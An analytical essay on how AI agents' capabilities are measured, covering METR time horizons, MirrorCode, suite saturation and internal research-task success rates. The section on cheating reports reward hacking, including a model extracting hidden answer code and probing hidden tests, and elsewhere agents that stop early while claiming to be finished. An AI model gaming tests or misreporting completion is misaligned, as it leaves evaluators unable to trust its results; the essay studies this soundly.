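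But *k* may be weak evidence about recovery. Ord had also pointed out that some tasks are probably harder than others per minute of human time. Agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the long tasks they complete are disproportionately easy. The hazard rate averaged over the whole suite would then seem to fall even if it were constant within every task. Mixing people of different ability would have the same effect on the human curve.

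*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reported the opposite pattern. Nine models attempted synthetic tasks of different lengths, such as keeping track of several account balances. A constant chance of failure per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Within long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which Mittal took to mean that the chance of failure per step was rising.

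That conclusion doesn't follow, because the average includes steps taken after the first mistake. The agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so accuracy would have fallen even if the chance of a first mistake had stayed the same. The models were also old or small by 2026 standards, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a different problem with the constant-hazard model. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 and used a language model to classify the failures. As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate. If a long task were just a series of short ones, the mix of failures should have stayed about the same.

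Agents can also fail by stopping too early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks on which an agent can keep improving its score until time runs out. In 66% of the runs, the agent stopped by itself, typically after using about a third of its time. Most of these agents said they had finished. But in other runs where the same model had a similar score on the same task and kept working, it gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average.

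Greater persistence could therefore raise scores even if a model's work got no better. Zheng and colleagues compared models at one point in time, so they don't show that newer models persist longer. GPT-5.5 was one of the first two models to complete AISI's range The Last Ones, but it was also one of the two quickest to stop on AutoLab. The two that stopped soonest gained the least for the time they were allowed, but the most for the time they spent working.

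Fewer mistakes, better repairs and more persistence should all help with real work as well as benchmarks. The evidence is strongest for a lower rate of fatal mistakes.

### Using AI to speed up AI research

Developers now use their own models to build the next ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that model capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

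Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress. A model's abilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

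Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experiment computing)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra very tentatively estimates that the speedup needed by now is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

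A less direct estimate gives a lower minimum. According to a July entry in METR's *Notes*, Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa calculated that this implied coding agents alone had sped up each researcher more than twofold. If the speedup were only twofold, discoveries would come about 40% faster under Cotra's square-root rule, and overall progress would speed up by less than that.

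Faster research could help explain why models saturated tests so quickly in 2026, but it probably didn't start the trend. Epoch traced the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, while METR's comparison covers the year from October 2025. The public evidence for a recent speedup also depends on benchmarks, since it relies heavily on an internal version of Epoch's capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that results from public models alone could reflect steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

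Better training methods would make models more useful for whatever tasks developers train them on. If developers train them mainly on checkable tasks, benchmark scores will still rise faster than usefulness on other tasks.

### How long a suite can last

Evaluators build test suites for the models they have or expect to have soon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. That left plenty of room to measure improvement in early 2025, when the best model had a horizon of 59 minutes.

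If a suite's tasks reach *k* times the current horizon, and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the suite will last for

*L* = *D* × log₂(*k*) months

METR's eight-hour tasks were about eight times as long as the best model's horizon, so the horizon had to double three times to reach them. At the rate METR had measured, one doubling every seven months, that would have taken 21 months. But Claude Opus 4.6 came out only about a year later, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours. METR's plan was reasonable given the trend it knew about, but horizons then began doubling faster.

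The suite METR enlarged in January had less room to measure progress from the start. The best model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. That left 1.7 doublings, or less than seven months at four months per doubling. Mythos Preview reached the limit even sooner, when METR tested it in March, partly because Opus 4.5 was already about two months old when the enlarged suite came out.

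| Longest tasks relative to current horizon | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 months | 4 months | 3.6 months |
| 3.2 times | 12 months | 6.7 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 23 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 47 months | 27 months | 24 months |

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, a suite needs tasks about ten times as long as the current horizon to last a year. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, each task would have to take 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Getting one successful human attempt at each of 40 such tasks would take at least 6,400 hours, about two and a half times the total for METR's original suite.

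Models keep improving while a suite is being built, which shortens its useful life. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, a suite that takes five months to build and must then last a year needs tasks 26 times as long as the horizon when work begins. Each extra doubling time (*D* months) of useful life requires tasks twice as long, so costs grow exponentially with the suite's useful life.

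Models also saturate suites of much shorter tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes 37 benchmarks that test models without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had saturated four of them. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten, which made the fitted curve less suitable for estimating its horizon.

A suite's design affects only when its scores stop being informative. It has no effect on how useful the models are.

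### Whether cheating explains the scores

A less flattering explanation is that models have learned to pass tests without doing the work. Reinforcement learning can encourage this, because it rewards whatever passes the scorer, including tricks the task's designer didn't anticipate. Telling a model not to cheat may not help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports one test in which the rate of reward hacking rose from 80% with the original prompt to 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer probably intended.

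Reward hacking can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests.

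METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no results. METR considered none of these figures robust. The standard rule prevents detected cheating from inflating a score, but it may understate a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

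The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to check each run's reasoning and actions for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's May assessment of agents at four AI companies, cheating was involved in 16% of successes on hard tasks.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose a model seems to pass 80% of four-hour tasks, but 16% of those passes are undetected cheating. Its success rate without cheating is about 67%. With a slope of β = 0.6 in METR's formula, its horizon falls from 20 hours to 9. That is a serious error for a single model, but only slightly more than one doubling, and METR's estimates rose by at least four doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. Undetected cheating on this scale could not account for most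 of that rise.

Developers could also train models on tasks that closely resemble those in the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's HCAST paper lists the topics of its tasks, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results included only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. The model failed all six. Training on similar contests might therefore have raised its horizon considerably without making it better at other work. This shows that the measure is easy to influence, but not that any developer has influenced it this way.

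Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for the overall trend, given the results on private tasks. The best scores on FrontierCode rose quickly even though Cognition keeps the tasks private, and both Astra models completed Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. Leaving out TH1.1's public tasks made little difference to most models' horizons. Contamination may have mattered more in SWE-bench Verified.

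Private tasks can't rule out narrow training, because they often test the same skills as public ones. A model trained on thousands of hacking contests would probably do better on AISI's private networks, and it would also be better at attacking real ones. But this wouldn't show that it had become any better at choosing a research direction.

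## Building longer and harder tasks: MirrorCode and METR's November 2026 suite

To find the limits of a model that can do days of skilled work, evaluators need tasks that take people even longer, and they need to know how long. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. For example, two successful attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks take 3,200 hours of expert work, which would easily cost more than a million dollars.

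Epoch AI and METR responded by building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model rebuilds an existing program and the original program supplies the right answers. In November, METR also extended its time-horizon chart with a harder set of tasks, TH2, and reported on other work that can't be scored automatically.

### What a long task costs

The 3,200 hours cover only successful attempts. On the longer tasks in METR's original suite, people failed about half the time. If they also failed about half of the 32-hour tasks, and gave up halfway through on average, 100 successes would come with about 100 failures averaging 16 hours each. The total would be 4,800 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for a dozen specialists. At the pace METR reported in November, the best models' horizon would grow by more than half in those ten weeks.

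Finding the specialists is also hard. In the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an April critique of the time-horizon chart, one contributor wrote that the incomplete timings for METR's two main task sets had already taken several researcher-years. Another argued that only very good programmers can finish tasks longer than about eight hours. If so, the recorded times for the longest tasks come from unusually strong programmers, and an ordinary professional would take even longer.

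Evaluators time people once, but they pay for model runs again with every new model. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* says that many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1–10 per attempt. Within that limit, running 50 tasks six times each, as METR does, would cost at most $3,000 per model. At $251 per run, the cost of one successful MirrorCode run, it would cost about $75,000. The most expensive MirrorCode run that Epoch mentions cost $2,600. At that price, the 300 runs would cost $780,000, nearly as much as timing people.

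That $2,600 run also lasted 19 days. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days for an evaluation published on 1 September (METR, 2026), and three weeks later it reported the same period of access for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). A 19-day run would not fit into either period, so an evaluator who wants to test models before release also needs longer access from developers.

### Why length is not enough

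Evaluators could avoid some of this expense by joining short tasks together, but the result would not test whether a model can carry a plan through a long project, because no task would depend on any other. Suppose a model solves 99% of one-hour problems. Its chance of solving all of a thousand such problems is about 0.004%, so a test that required every answer to be right would make the model look incapable of thousand-hour work, even though it would solve about 990 of the problems if given them one at a time.

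In a coherent task, early choices affect later work. A programmer who picks a poor way to store data on Monday may not notice until a new feature fails on Thursday, and then has to work out which earlier decisions to undo. Only a task with such connections can expose the planning and memory failures that Wang and colleagues found more often as tasks got longer.

One commenter on the April critique dismissed METR's 16-hour tasks as "two 8-hour tasks stapled together". A model's success rate would be a poor way to check this. On the curve used in earlier examples (β = 0.6), a model with a 16-hour horizon passes 65% of eight-hour tasks, so it would pass two unrelated ones in a row about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a typical 16-hour task. Detecting that difference would take a great many tasks, and reading them to see whether the second half depends on the first would be quicker.

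Real projects that take more than 16 hours are rarely self-contained. Much of the work involves colleagues, customers or knowledge of why someone made an earlier decision. If an evaluator removes all this, a model can do the task alone on a test machine, but the task is less like the job. The commenter who described the researcher-years of timing expected the difficulty of building tasks to grow exponentially with their length, and their validity to decline.

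Longer tasks are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each hour of work carried a 1% chance of running into a mistake in the instructions or the scoring, a one-hour task would almost always be sound, but a 32-hour task would have a 27% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a 160-hour task an 80% chance. The surest way to find these mistakes is for a person to complete the task, so an evaluator who saves money on human attempts also loses the best check on whether the task is possible.

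Grading also gets harder, because there are many good ways to complete a large project. SWE-bench's hidden tests sometimes rejected working fixes only a few lines long because a function had a different name. A scorer for several weeks of programming has to allow thousands of such differences and still reject work that fails.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

MirrorCode solves much of the grading problem by grading only the program's output. The model must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly on a set of tests. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, programming-language interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics.

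On 10 April, Epoch announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch believed would take a human engineer weeks. The full benchmark followed in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch's MirrorCode page now describes a run by the newer Opus 4.7 on gotree, a 16,000-line toolkit with more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Epoch estimates that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, while the Opus 4.7 run took 14 hours and cost $251.

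Grading such a run takes almost no effort. Evaluators feed the same input to the original program and to the copy, then compare the outputs. They don't need an expert to write an answer key, and the model can organise its code and name its functions as it likes, or even use a different programming language. Some tests stay hidden while the model works, so it can't pass by storing a table of known inputs and outputs.

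The original program also proves that the required behaviour is possible. AISI had no proof that Zero Energy could be completed until a model completed it. A MirrorCode task could still be unfair if the model had no way to discover some obscure behaviour, but Epoch says every task provides enough information.

Generous budgets matter as much as the grading. With a $10 limit, Opus 4.7 would have stopped after about 4% of what it spent on gotree, and the benchmark would have recorded a failure caused by the budget. For its public leaderboard, Epoch allows each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days, which would still have cut off the 19-day run.

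### What a complete specification leaves out

A model working on MirrorCode never has to decide what the software should do, because the original program already defines it. People who write new software spend much of their time asking users what they need, choosing what to leave out and deciding when the result is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

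The tests also compare only outputs, so a copy could pass them all and still be too badly organised to change safely. The project maintainers in METR's SWE-bench study rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, partly for reasons like this. Testing behaviour alone would miss such problems in a 16,000-line program just as it would in a short one.

It is also unclear how coherent the tasks are. If gotree's 40 commands shared nothing, the project would be closer to 40 tasks of about 2 to 17 hours each than to one task of 2 to 17 weeks. The commands probably share a good deal, such as the code that reads a tree and keeps it in memory, and a model that designed that code badly would have to repair many commands at once. But a model could still build and check most of the commands one at a time, which makes it easier to recover from a mistake.

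Getting nearly everything right is still hard. If a model had one independent attempt at each of 40 commands, it would need a 98.3% success rate per command to get all of them right half the time. The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one that checked an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates.

These features may explain why MirrorCode results look much stronger than METR's time horizons. METR gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, which implies, under its formula with β = 0.6, that the model would complete 16% of two-week tasks and 3% of 17-week ones. One success on a task that long would not be very surprising, but regular successes would mean that models are much better at rebuilding programs than at most other work that takes people equally long. It would then be wrong to treat "weeks of work" on MirrorCode as a general time horizon.

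The human times are also much less certain than METR's. Epoch estimates that rebuilding gotree would take an engineer 80 to 680 hours, a range that spans a factor of 8.5, or about three doublings. Narrowing that range would require an engineer to rebuild the program.

### How quickly MirrorCode filled up

Models could already solve most of MirrorCode when it came out. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the paper's results: at least one run got a perfect score for 17 of the 25 programs, and above 99% for four more. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, at $100 to $400 per rebuild. Import AI describes the benchmark as hard but "perhaps a little too easy".

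The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, however, reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with an average score of only 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. This is compatible with the count of 17, because a program is counted if a single run succeeds. If models had a 20% chance of solving a program on each run, they would have a 93% chance of at least one success in 12 runs. The average score is therefore a better guide to what a user can expect from one attempt, while the count of 17 better reflects what models can do with repeated attempts.

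A METR employee who replied to the April critique was already disappointed with MirrorCode, writing that it had turned out to be less representative of METR's existing tasks and that models seemed to have partly saturated it during its development. Making the tasks long had not prevented this. Models completed projects that Epoch estimated would take a human weeks, and the few tasks they still failed were so large that a person might need months.

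Memorization may have raised the scores, since the programs are open source and models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch screened the programs for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that showed none and failed on some that did, so memorization was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The screening doesn't show how much memorization raised the scores, because a model could partly remember a program's design without being able to reproduce its code.

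The leaderboard partly guards against this by requiring most programs to be written in two languages, usually the popular Go and the much rarer Ada. A model that has memorized a program in Go can't simply copy it out in Ada, though it can reuse the design. The risk will grow for future models, because Epoch has published 22 of the 25 programs as ready-made tasks. A large gap between a model's scores on these and on the three private programs would be a warning sign, but three programs are too few to detect a small gap.

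### A horizon of 27 hours

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's January suite could not have supported an estimate that high. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

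Unlike the horizon, the comparison with people doesn't depend on a task's length in hours. If a model and an engineer get the same problem and the model's program runs faster, the model did better, whether the problem normally takes 10 hours or 30. But this comparison also becomes less useful once models beat nearly everyone tested, because the human results no longer help to show how much better the next model is.

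Some optimization tasks can still separate models at that point because they have no maximum score. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 included Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. There might always be a faster method, so the task is hard to saturate. It is also easy to score and can rank models, but it can't extend the time-horizon chart because a shorter training time can't be converted into hours of human work.

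### Placing tasks that are too long to time

Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original suite. Evaluators have little alternative to estimating how long such tasks take. An expert can divide a project into parts, guess the time for each and add them up. Evaluators can then compare the same expert's guesses with measured times on shorter tasks and correct for any tendency to guess too high or too low. This correction depends on experts misjudging a three-week project in the same way as a three-hour one.

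Averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of random errors in the guesses. In a note for METR, Alexander Barry put 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four of a task's true length. If the errors on 40 tasks were independent, their average would usually be within a factor of about 1.4. But if every expert guessed twice the true length, the average would be wrong by a factor of two no matter how many tasks METR used.

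The commenter who mentioned the researcher-years of timing also suggested using AI models to judge difficulty, calibrated on tasks with known times. This would remove most of the cost of human attempts, but it risks a shared error. The WeirdML analysis, which used language models' guesses in this way, produced human times that seemed far too high. The commenter thought METR might soon be able to tell whether AI was making researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon was longer than 200 hours.

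Only part of an error in the new tasks' lengths carries over to the horizon, because the curve is also fitted to results on the old tasks. Suppose a model passes 80% of accurately timed four-hour tasks and 30% of new tasks that experts estimate at 100 hours. The kind of curve METR uses, drawn through these two points, crosses 50% at about 29 hours. The table shows how the horizon changes if the experts' estimate is wrong. Its last column assumes that the best horizon was one hour 18 months earlier, roughly the level on METR's chart in early 2025.

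| True length of the new tasks | 50% horizon | Doubling time over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 19 hours | 4.2 months |
| 100 hours, as estimated | 29 hours | 3.7 months |
| 200 hours | 45 hours | 3.3 months |

A twofold error in the human times for the new tasks changes the horizon by a factor of about 1.5 but the doubling time by only 10–15%. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's earlier data also found the horizons less robust than the trend. If all of METR's human times were off by a shared factor as large as the typical gap between two people, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

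### Joining old tasks to new ones

Old and new tasks can both be measured by how long they take humans, but two suites measured this way can still give different results for the same model. When METR enlarged its original suite in January, some models' horizons rose and others fell, probably because the new tasks differed in difficulty from old ones of similar length.

Evaluators can look for this problem by giving the same models both sets of tasks. If a model passes 60% of the old 10-hour tasks but 30% of the new ones, either the times are wrong or the new tasks differ in some other way that affects models' performance. This check works only at lengths both sets cover. METR's older suite has few tasks longer than 16 hours and none longer than about 30, so it is little help for checking tasks that take weeks.

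Nguyen and Fithian recommended in October that people read time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. A plot of model difficulty against human time could show, for example, that 100-hour tasks are barely harder for models than 30-hour ones. They had already found a similar flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

A rough comparison suggests that METR's older and newer horizon estimates do not form one continuous trend. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, and METR's published estimate of its horizon was 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a model on the trend in February would have had a horizon of about 7 hours if the 27-hour model dates from September, or about 5 hours if it dates from November.

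The January suite probably exaggerated horizons near its upper limit, although Opus 4.6 may instead have been ahead of the trend. The 7-hour figure is close to the 6.8 to 7.9 hours that Barry got for Opus 4.6 after correcting for noise in the human times. If the January suite did exaggerate horizons, a growth rate calculated from 12 hours on the old suite to 27 on the new one will understate the pace of recent progress.

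### Twenty-seven hours and "a work week"

The news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A full-time week is usually 40 hours, which is longer than 27 hours, or about three and a half eight-hour days.

The difference between 27 and 40 hours is about half a doubling, or two months of progress at METR's pace. With β = 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 40-hour task about 42% of the time. "About a work week" overstates METR's result, but by a small amount compared with the uncertainty in that result. One could also defend the phrase because few people do 40 hours of concentrated work in a week.

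"Can finish" is the more misleading part, because METR's figure is the task length at which the model fails half the time. On the same curve, an 80% chance of success corresponds to about five and a half hours of human work. Those hours are also how long a skilled newcomer to the project would take, and the tasks have answers that someone can check. An employer who gave the model a typical employee's work for the week would often not get finished work back.

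### Tasks that call for judgment

METR had seen signs of a different weakness before November. In June, when METR could not find the limit of Claude Mythos 5 with 38 hard software tasks, it also gave the model a more open-ended research task. The model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. For Mythos 5.1, METR used a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

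The November report included tasks that require the kind of judgment AI researchers use. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task is close to METR's own work, so its researchers were well qualified to judge whether a design would be worth using. Grading is slow because an expert has to read each proposal and look for flaws that may not be obvious until someone tries to build the test.

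Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements conflict unless the bar is lower than usefulness. It may be, for instance if a design could clear it by being sensible enough to discuss, but Newsroom America doesn't define it.

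Both statements support the conclusion that models had improved a good deal at this work in a year and that their designs were still marginal at best. They don't establish that models can't produce a useful design. If METR's staff had found no useful ones among 20 proposals, for example, the true rate could still have been as high as 17%. Even one good idea in ten might be useful to a lab if a researcher could recognise it quickly, but much less so if recognising it took a day.

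In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), on both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes LMCA as more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, assembled by the nonprofit Redwood Research. Experts and a model each score every argument, and the evaluators compare the scores.

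This makes judgment easy to grade, because the experts have to score each argument only once. But success means agreeing with the experts, so if a model noticed a flaw that they had all missed and gave the argument a lower score, that score would count as a mistake. LMCA can therefore track models as they approach expert level but would be a poor measure of ability beyond it. It also tests whether a model can recognise a good argument, which may be easier than producing one.

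Todd argues that weak results on such tasks are often mistaken for slow progress. Models' LMCA scores have risen steadily since 2023, and if the trend continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd also cites a test of research taste in which models design experiments. A model with better taste reaches the same result with less computing power, and scores on this test began rising faster around the start of 2026.

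This is good evidence that models are improving at work once thought too vague to measure, but weaker evidence about work that is still hard to measure, since every example comes from a test that can be scored. A developer could train a model on any of these tests. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, but expects even those to improve fast.

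Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more creative tests, was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work and thought that understanding it properly would take much more research. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A judgment such as "borderline above the bar" can show that a model has improved, but it can't be used to calculate a doubling time. METR's staff might also set the bar higher next year after seeing better proposals.

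## Success on real research tasks inside AI companies

AI companies have another source of evidence about messier work in the tasks their own researchers give agents all day. New tasks keep arriving, so models can't saturate them as they did METR's January suite. But researchers choose tasks because they need the work done, and nobody keeps the difficulty constant. If agents succeed more often in October than in March, the agents may have improved, or the researchers may have learned which tasks to give them.

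### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finished research tasks without human intervention. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers might have changed what they assigned to agents.

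OpenAI had described its earlier method in September in another report, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI used these estimates where METR uses timed human attempts. The records cover most of the research organization's use of coding agents, including by people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

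OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could skew the success rate considerably. If 30 of every 100 tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded on 32 of the other 70, the measured rate would be 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if agents failed all the unclear tasks, to 62%, if they succeeded on all of them.

By contrast, the rule that nobody may intervene makes agents look less useful than they are. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents finished unaided were less than half of their successes, so they finished more than 70% in total. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so it is hard to say how much labor agents saved on the tasks where they had help.

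OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as an AI that works on clearly specified research jobs under human direction and can handle some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If October's success rates kept falling with task length at about the same pace, agents would finish roughly 15% of three-day tasks unaided. So the announcement fits the records only if an intern may fail often or need a lot of direction.

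### Monitoring runs and writing serving code

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that, from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that required monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that required writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. In October, the success rate was only 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones.

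In METR's formula, with the slope used in earlier examples (β = 0.6), a drop in success rate from 79% to 25% corresponds to making a task 16 times longer. Task length may explain some of the difference, since both rates cover tasks of all durations and monitoring tasks may be shorter. Even so, a single time horizon for "AI research" would predict success poorly for either kind of work.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In its September report, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, so the success rates probably reflect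 very little planning of this kind.

### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that records like these contradict the usual picture of AI progress. He had already expressed scepticism about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted by extrapolating METR's chart. The predicted length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

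Naam also gives a larger pair of ratios, based on an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam takes the Google figure from the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, a model it released in October. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reaches a similarly modest conclusion. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it reports that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Similar results at two companies make it less likely that the gap is explained by something peculiar to OpenAI's staff or projects. But Naam describes Google as starting to emulate OpenAI's disclosures, and if Google also copied the method, the two figures could share the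 same errors.

The horizons on the other side of Naam's comparison are estimated from scores on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), not measured by METR. An analyst can relate ECI scores to time horizons for models that have both, then use that relationship to estimate a horizon for any model with an ECI score. One objection Naam answers is that the index might not be the ideal measure for this.

The index can be checked against METR's November results. Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, which implies an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours if β = 0.6. The index's estimates are 6.6 hours (12 minutes × 33) and 6.2 hours (9 minutes × 41), so it is not far off for the smaller ratios. Using the METR-based figure instead would only reduce OpenAI's ratio from 33 to about 27.

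The larger ratios are much less reliable. Naam's 26.7 hours is a horizon at 80% success, while METR's similar figure of 27 hours is at 50%. Naam's figure is about five times the 80% horizon that METR's measurement implies for the best public models. The ratios of 133 and 177 depend mostly on an extrapolation that METR's later results don't support, at least for public models.

### Whether the gap is growing

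Naam says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The four success rates OpenAI gave for March and October allow a rough test of this claim over a slightly longer period. The calculation below assigns each group of tasks the geometric mean of its range's endpoints, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and fits the same kind of curve that METR uses. March and October have separate slopes in the first two rows, as in METR's method, and a shared slope in the last two.

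| Internal horizon at OpenAI | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, shared slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80%, shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly changes, which agrees with Naam. On METR's trend, the horizon would have nearly quadrupled over the same seven months, so the gap between the two would have almost tripled. With a shared slope, OpenAI's horizon grows at almost the same pace as METR's, so the gap doesn't grow.

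The data aren't enough to choose between these. The shared slope reproduces all four of OpenAI's published rates to within 1.5 percentage points, a difference that a small change in how the classifier judges success could easily produce. Both kinds of 80% horizon are also well below two hours, where the curve has no data from these two groups of tasks. OpenAI has tracked other task lengths too, so Naam may have had better evidence for the 80% horizon. But the two groups that got the most attention don't show that the gap is growing. A shared slope also predicted missing results better than separate slopes when Barry, and then Nguyen and Fithian, tested METR's data.

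The gap is smaller at 50% success, which also requires less extrapolation. METR's 27 hours is 11 or 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 to 2.5 hours.

### Anthropic's lead and impossible tasks

Naam also answers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched those estimates to the companies' own models. It might explain the step from 33 to 133, which is two doublings, or about seven months of progress at METR's November pace. But autumn test results show no clear lead of that size. GPT-6 Astra scored about six points below Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, and it completed AISI's Zero Energy range, which Claude Mythos 5 never completed.

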